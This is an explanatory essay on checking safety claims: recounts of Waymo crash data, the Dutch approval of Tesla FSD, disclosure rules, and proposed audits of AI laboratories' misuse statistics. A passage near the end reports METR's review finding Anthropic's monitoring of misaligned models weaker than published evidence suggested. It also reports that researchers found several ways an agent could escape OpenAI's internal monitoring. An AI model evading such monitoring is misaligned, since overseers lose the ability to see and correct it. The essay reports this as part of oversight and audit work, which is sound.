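In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published a recount of federal reports about cars capable of driving themselves. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Excluding those that happened off public roads, involved a human driving, weren't crashes or were described in too little detail left 736.

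Three researchers read the operator's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which a light bump can break. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag and usually excluded those after which someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of them had to agree on a classification, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

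They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. Counting every "maybe" as a "yes", they judged 22% of the crashes reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles. The baseline was police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, without freeways:

| City | Waymo's reportable crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
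|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result says almost nothing about safety. With only two crashes, Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. (The study's text gives the difference as 3%, apparently from rounded rates. The 4% comes from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release.)

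The result depends heavily on which crashes count as reportable. Before any were excluded on that basis, the sample had 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases gives 0.50 per million miles, or 88% fewer than the human rate. The first comparison is unfair because it compares every Waymo scrape with only the human crashes that people reported to the police. The second leaves out crashes that many drivers would have reported. IIHS's figure of 68% is a cautious choice between the two.

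A check against federal data suggests that the researchers weren't too lenient. The data record police involvement in only 68% of the "yes" cases and 42% of the "maybe" cases, but also in 16% of the "no" cases. If that 16% applies to Waymo's driverless cars and all those crashes should have counted, the reduction would be about 44%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since police may attend a blocked road without filing a crash report.

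### Comparing IIHS's figures with Waymo's

For crashes causing injury, IIHS and Waymo arrive at almost the same reduction from very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS, to December 2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes, while IIHS excludes Waymo crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported. The agreement between their results is better evidence than either result alone because the two methods rest on different assumptions.

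The gap is much wider in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer. Some of the gap arises because the 35% covers all reportable crashes, while the 90% covers only those with injuries. For injury crashes, IIHS's figures show a 76% reduction.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's cars drove mainly within San Francisco, while IIHS's baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's researchers had earlier calculated a rate of 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles for San Francisco County, more than twice IIHS's 2.40. With the county rate as the baseline, the 35% reduction in IIHS's comparison would become 73%.

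The official human mileage for the area also jumped by 29% in 2024, possibly because of a data error or a change in state reporting. If the jump isn't real, it makes human drivers look safer than they were. Using the 2023 human rate for the whole period would raise the reduction from 35% to 43%. So 35% is probably too low, but IIHS's choice of baseline was reasonable, because it used standard federal mileage data and narrowing the data to the county would have required further assumptions.

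### What IIHS couldn't check

IIHS took Waymo's mileage from a paper by Waymo's researchers, because the federal government doesn't collect it. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the 68% difference, since Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to erase it.

Waymo was the only company that published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a crash rate. The researchers judged 35% of the incidents at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, to be reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's larger share doesn't mean that its cars crashed more often per mile, because having fewer minor bumps would also raise the share.

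The operators also supplied the accounts of the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the federal reports by a similar standard. On a sample restricted to match IIHS's, the model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%.

Jang also found that operators' written accounts leave out important facts. The model rejected 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed. In all 20, the written account didn't mention the airbag, although another part of the form did. IIHS's researchers avoided this mistake by counting any airbag noted in the federal data. But a recount can't recover a fact that the operator left out of the whole form.

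Recounting crashes also wouldn't correct injury rates for empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes, 31 were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, IIHS's 81% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74%. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't better driving, and robotaxis could lose some of that benefit by adding traffic.

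### RDW reviews Tesla's data

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has seen data on FSD that outside researchers haven't. It approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026 and is seeking approval across the European Union. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, expects that member states may vote on 15 December. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

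RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a review of Tesla's evidence and separate tests. RDW checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and its data experts reviewed the statistical analysis. The baseline was recent Teslas without FSD that met European safety rules, a much fairer comparison than the average American car. RDW also spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe.

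On paper, this is a stronger review than any outsider has made of Tesla's American figures, but RDW has published few of the results. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April and "at least as safe" in June, without giving data for either statement. The head of RDW had earlier told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (*Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, 2026).

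Outsiders need definitions to interpret one figure that RDW did publish. RDW reports that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". At the rate for newer Teslas driven manually in Europe, they would have had about 17 collisions over that distance, about four of them major. Having no collisions at all would be strong evidence for FSD, but the evidence would be much weaker if "relevant" means only collisions that FSD caused. Tesla's own claim after 23.6 million European kilometres implied about three collisions with FSD, although the two figures may not cover the same driving.

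Regulators elsewhere have raised doubts about both the evidence and the system. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla presented Swedish officials with its claim of a sevenfold advantage. RDW responded that it doesn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics, but didn't say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. Norway's road authority, which has seen RDW's data, has told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than those data do.

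In emails Reuters obtained, Nordic officials worried about speeding and icy roads, while a Danish official praised FSD's driving in Copenhagen's rush hour. France's transport minister said in July that the country wouldn't approve the system in its current form, because of speeding and weak driver monitoring. Finland's agency said FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver, but questioned whether drivers could take over safely after a sudden mistake.

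In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, ETSC asks RDW for evidence of a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance systems already compulsory in Europe, such as automatic emergency braking. RDW may already have the answer, since its baseline was recent Teslas that met European rules. If RDW published the collisions and kilometres for both the FSD Supervised and baseline groups, others could check.

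The system has also changed since the approval. Tesla had defended driving above the speed limit by reporting that, in 708 samples of European driving, FSD almost always kept to the speed of the surrounding traffic. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut how far FSD may exceed the limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The change probably makes the cars safer, but the earlier evidence describes a system with different limits. RDW now requires monthly instead of yearly reports, which should help it notice such differences.

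### The senators' letter

American regulators have less data about exposure. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's claims, pointing out that companies don't have to give the agency their mileage or the number of cars they operate. NHTSA also doesn't require anyone to verify the safety statistics that companies publish, so a company can obey the crash-reporting rule and still advertise a misleading figure.

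The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims of being seven or ten times safer, and why it lets Tesla black out the details of its crash reports. They noted that the agency appears to have the power to reject confidentiality claims. They want companies to report mileage, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim, along with incidents without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance.

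NHTSA describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies. That matches the rule's purpose, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking the rankings that companies publish themselves. Tesla already displays a live counter of total mileage, so outsiders mainly lack the breakdown of those miles by road, place and software version.

Teoh and colleagues make similar recommendations after cleaning the data by hand. They want one main record for each crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and a ban on blacking out whole accounts. They also want monthly mileage by location, with separate figures for driving with and without a human supervisor. With these changes, a researcher could calculate a crash rate from the downloaded data without first reading hundreds of accounts.

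### The RAVE checklist and the evaluation contract

Researchers have already agreed on much of what a fair driving comparison needs. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist covers studies that compare an automated fleet's past crashes with a human benchmark. Analysts who follow it count the same kind of crash on both sides, allow for differences in reporting, and match the location, road type and operating conditions as closely as the data permit. The checklist is being turned into an international standard.

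Waymo has published an assessment of its own methods against the checklist. This helps readers find the weak points, but a company could meet every requirement for study design and still misclassify its crashes. Waymo's staff also wrote the checklist with other researchers, including Teoh and Kidd of IIHS. That was sensible, since Waymo knows the data best, but it means the company helped set the standard it says it meets.

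Lin and colleagues propose a more general version for any AI system in use, which they call an evaluation contract. A developer would start with the claim it wants to make and then state what evidence could support it. The contract has five parts, shown here with an invented claim that misuse of a chatbot fell by 30%:

| Possible mismatch | What the developer must state | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
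| Construct | Whether the event measures the thing claimed | Whether flagged conversations are a good measure of misuse |
| Exposure | The opportunities for an event | The number of conversations in each period |
| Domain | The users and conditions the claim covers | Whether it includes business customers |
| Capture | How events enter the data | How often the detector misses misuse |
| Governance | Who has access and who chose the comparison | Whether an outsider can repeat the count |

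The proposal is untested, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well it would work outside driving. It also doesn't specify how many conversations to sample or how to measure what a detector misses. A laboratory could fill in every row with vague statements, so an auditor would need more specific requirements.

### A list for AI laboratories

The faults in laboratories' comparisons suggest eight requirements:

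| Requirement | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|
| Fixed definitions of each event | A fall caused by a narrower definition |
| Exposure for each product and type of user | A fall caused by more low-risk traffic |
| Blind re-review of sampled unflagged traffic | Misuse the detector misses |
| Seeded test cases | A detector that has become less sensitive |
| Old and new models run on the same inputs | An improvement caused by easier requests or different settings |
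| Random holdouts | A fall that would have happened without the update |
| A dated log of changes in method | A break in the series |
| The right to publish | Selective release of good results |

For the re-review, the auditor should draw the sample, because a laboratory could otherwise leave out its worst traffic. The auditor would mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide the detector's verdict, the date and the model's name from the reviewers. A name could bias their judgment. In 14% of test cases in Jang's study, changing only the operator's name in a crash report changed the language model's verdict on whether the crash was serious, though some of these changes may have been random.

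Seeded test cases are violations that the auditor plants in ordinary traffic without telling the staff who run the detector. If the detector catches 80% of them one quarter and 70% the next, the auditor would need about 290 cases in each quarter to have an 80% chance of showing that the fall was more than luck. The auditor should reuse some cases each quarter to keep the results comparable, and add new ones in case the laboratory has trained its detector on the old ones.

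Running both models on the same requests gives a more precise comparison than using a different set for each. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 1,000 requests and the new one fails 70, with 40 failures in common. Then the old model alone fails 60 requests, and the new model alone fails 30. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The auditor should choose the requests without looking at either model's answers, and graders shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

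To compare two models in ordinary use, a laboratory can run a holdout, leaving a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old model for a few weeks while everyone else gets the new one. Both groups use the service at the same time, so a news event or a change in the mix of users affects them equally. If one conversation in 1,000 fails, a holdout with a million conversations would have about 1,000 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 6% of its true value.

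It would be wrong to withhold an urgent fix from people at risk of suicide just to measure its effect more accurately. For less urgent changes, a laboratory could release the update in stages and choose at random who gets it first. Everyone would receive it soon, and those still waiting would serve as a comparison group.

When a definition or detector has to change, the laboratory should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one reporting period. If the old detector finds 1,000 violations in a month and the new one finds 1,400, readers can see that a 40% rise in the next report may come entirely from the new detector. Waymo's public release notes are a useful model for logging such changes.

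### Reviews, promised auditors and legal duties

Outside reviews of AI laboratories have begun, but none covers the whole list. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

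METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public version couldn't have reached. However, METR was reviewing an argument about catastrophic risk, so its work doesn't verify a misuse rate or a fall in harmful answers.

The closest thing to a seeded test is probably METR and Redwood Research's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways an agent could escape the company's internal monitoring, and found several. Their work shows that the monitoring could be evaded, but doesn't measure what share of real incidents it missed.

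Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Reuters reported this month. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before the scope of the audits is settled. An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking any of the percentages it publishes.

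The law requires disclosure of some of the underlying facts:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk.
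- New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These laws mostly concern severe risks. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban would usually not cover a claim of "80% fewer harmful answers". None of the three laws requires a company to publish the number of agent runs behind an incident count. The EU's separate Digital Services Act requires indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, but OpenAI's report for 2024 gave no error rate.

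### Privacy, trade secrets and security

An auditor who has to read unflagged conversations could do so on the laboratory's premises, with names and account details removed, and take away only the totals. This would lower the privacy risk but not remove it, because people often identify themselves in what they write. A laboratory could also ask users for permission, but people who misuse the service would be unlikely to agree. The laboratory should publish the share of traffic that nobody may read, so readers know how much the audit left out.

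RDW says it is withholding its tests to protect trade secrets. Manufacturers share sensitive designs with regulators, and they might share less if they expected publication. But Reuters reports that RDW didn't explain how its conclusions about the system's performance could reveal such secrets. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep them private. A rival would learn very little about how to build a driving system from a count of collisions and kilometres.

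Laboratories have a somewhat better case for keeping the number of runs private, because traffic by product would show rivals which services are growing. They could publish the number six months late. They could also publish it as an index with the first period set to 100, which would let readers calculate the change in an incident rate without learning the number itself.

An auditor can publish a detector's overall sensitivity without revealing the requests that get past it. If a laboratory insists on removing evidence from the auditor's report, the report should describe what kind of evidence is missing and whether the omission makes the results look better or worse. METR's comment on Anthropic's monitoring shows that this is possible without publishing the examples.

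### Cost and auditors' independence

Recounting by hand is slow. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow, and Waymo has driven more than five times as many miles as their study covered. Jang's language model processed about 2,450 incidents, but its classifications changed in about 18% of the tests that altered only irrelevant details. A reasonable compromise is to let a model sort the easy cases and have people check a random sample of its decisions.

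The requirements also differ greatly in cost. Publishing definitions, exposure and a log of changes costs little, because a laboratory needs them for its own analysis. A few hundred seeded cases a quarter should be affordable for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Reading hundreds of thousands of unflagged conversations is much more expensive, so it makes sense to require it only of laboratories that advertise a falling misuse rate.

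An auditor whom the laboratory chooses and pays has a reason to avoid findings that might lose the contract. Refusing all company money wouldn't completely solve this, because outsiders still depend on the company for access, and few people have the necessary skills. It would be better if laboratories paid into a common fund, which a regulator used to appoint auditors for fixed terms. The auditor should agree on the tests before seeing the results and publish the contract, including any limits on access.

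Even a well-paid government agency may not satisfy outsiders if it keeps its evidence secret. Dudley Curtis, a spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council, told Reuters that Tesla should give its data to a university and have a qualified researcher verify it. This could also work for AI laboratories if the researcher is free to publish an unfavourable result without the company's approval.
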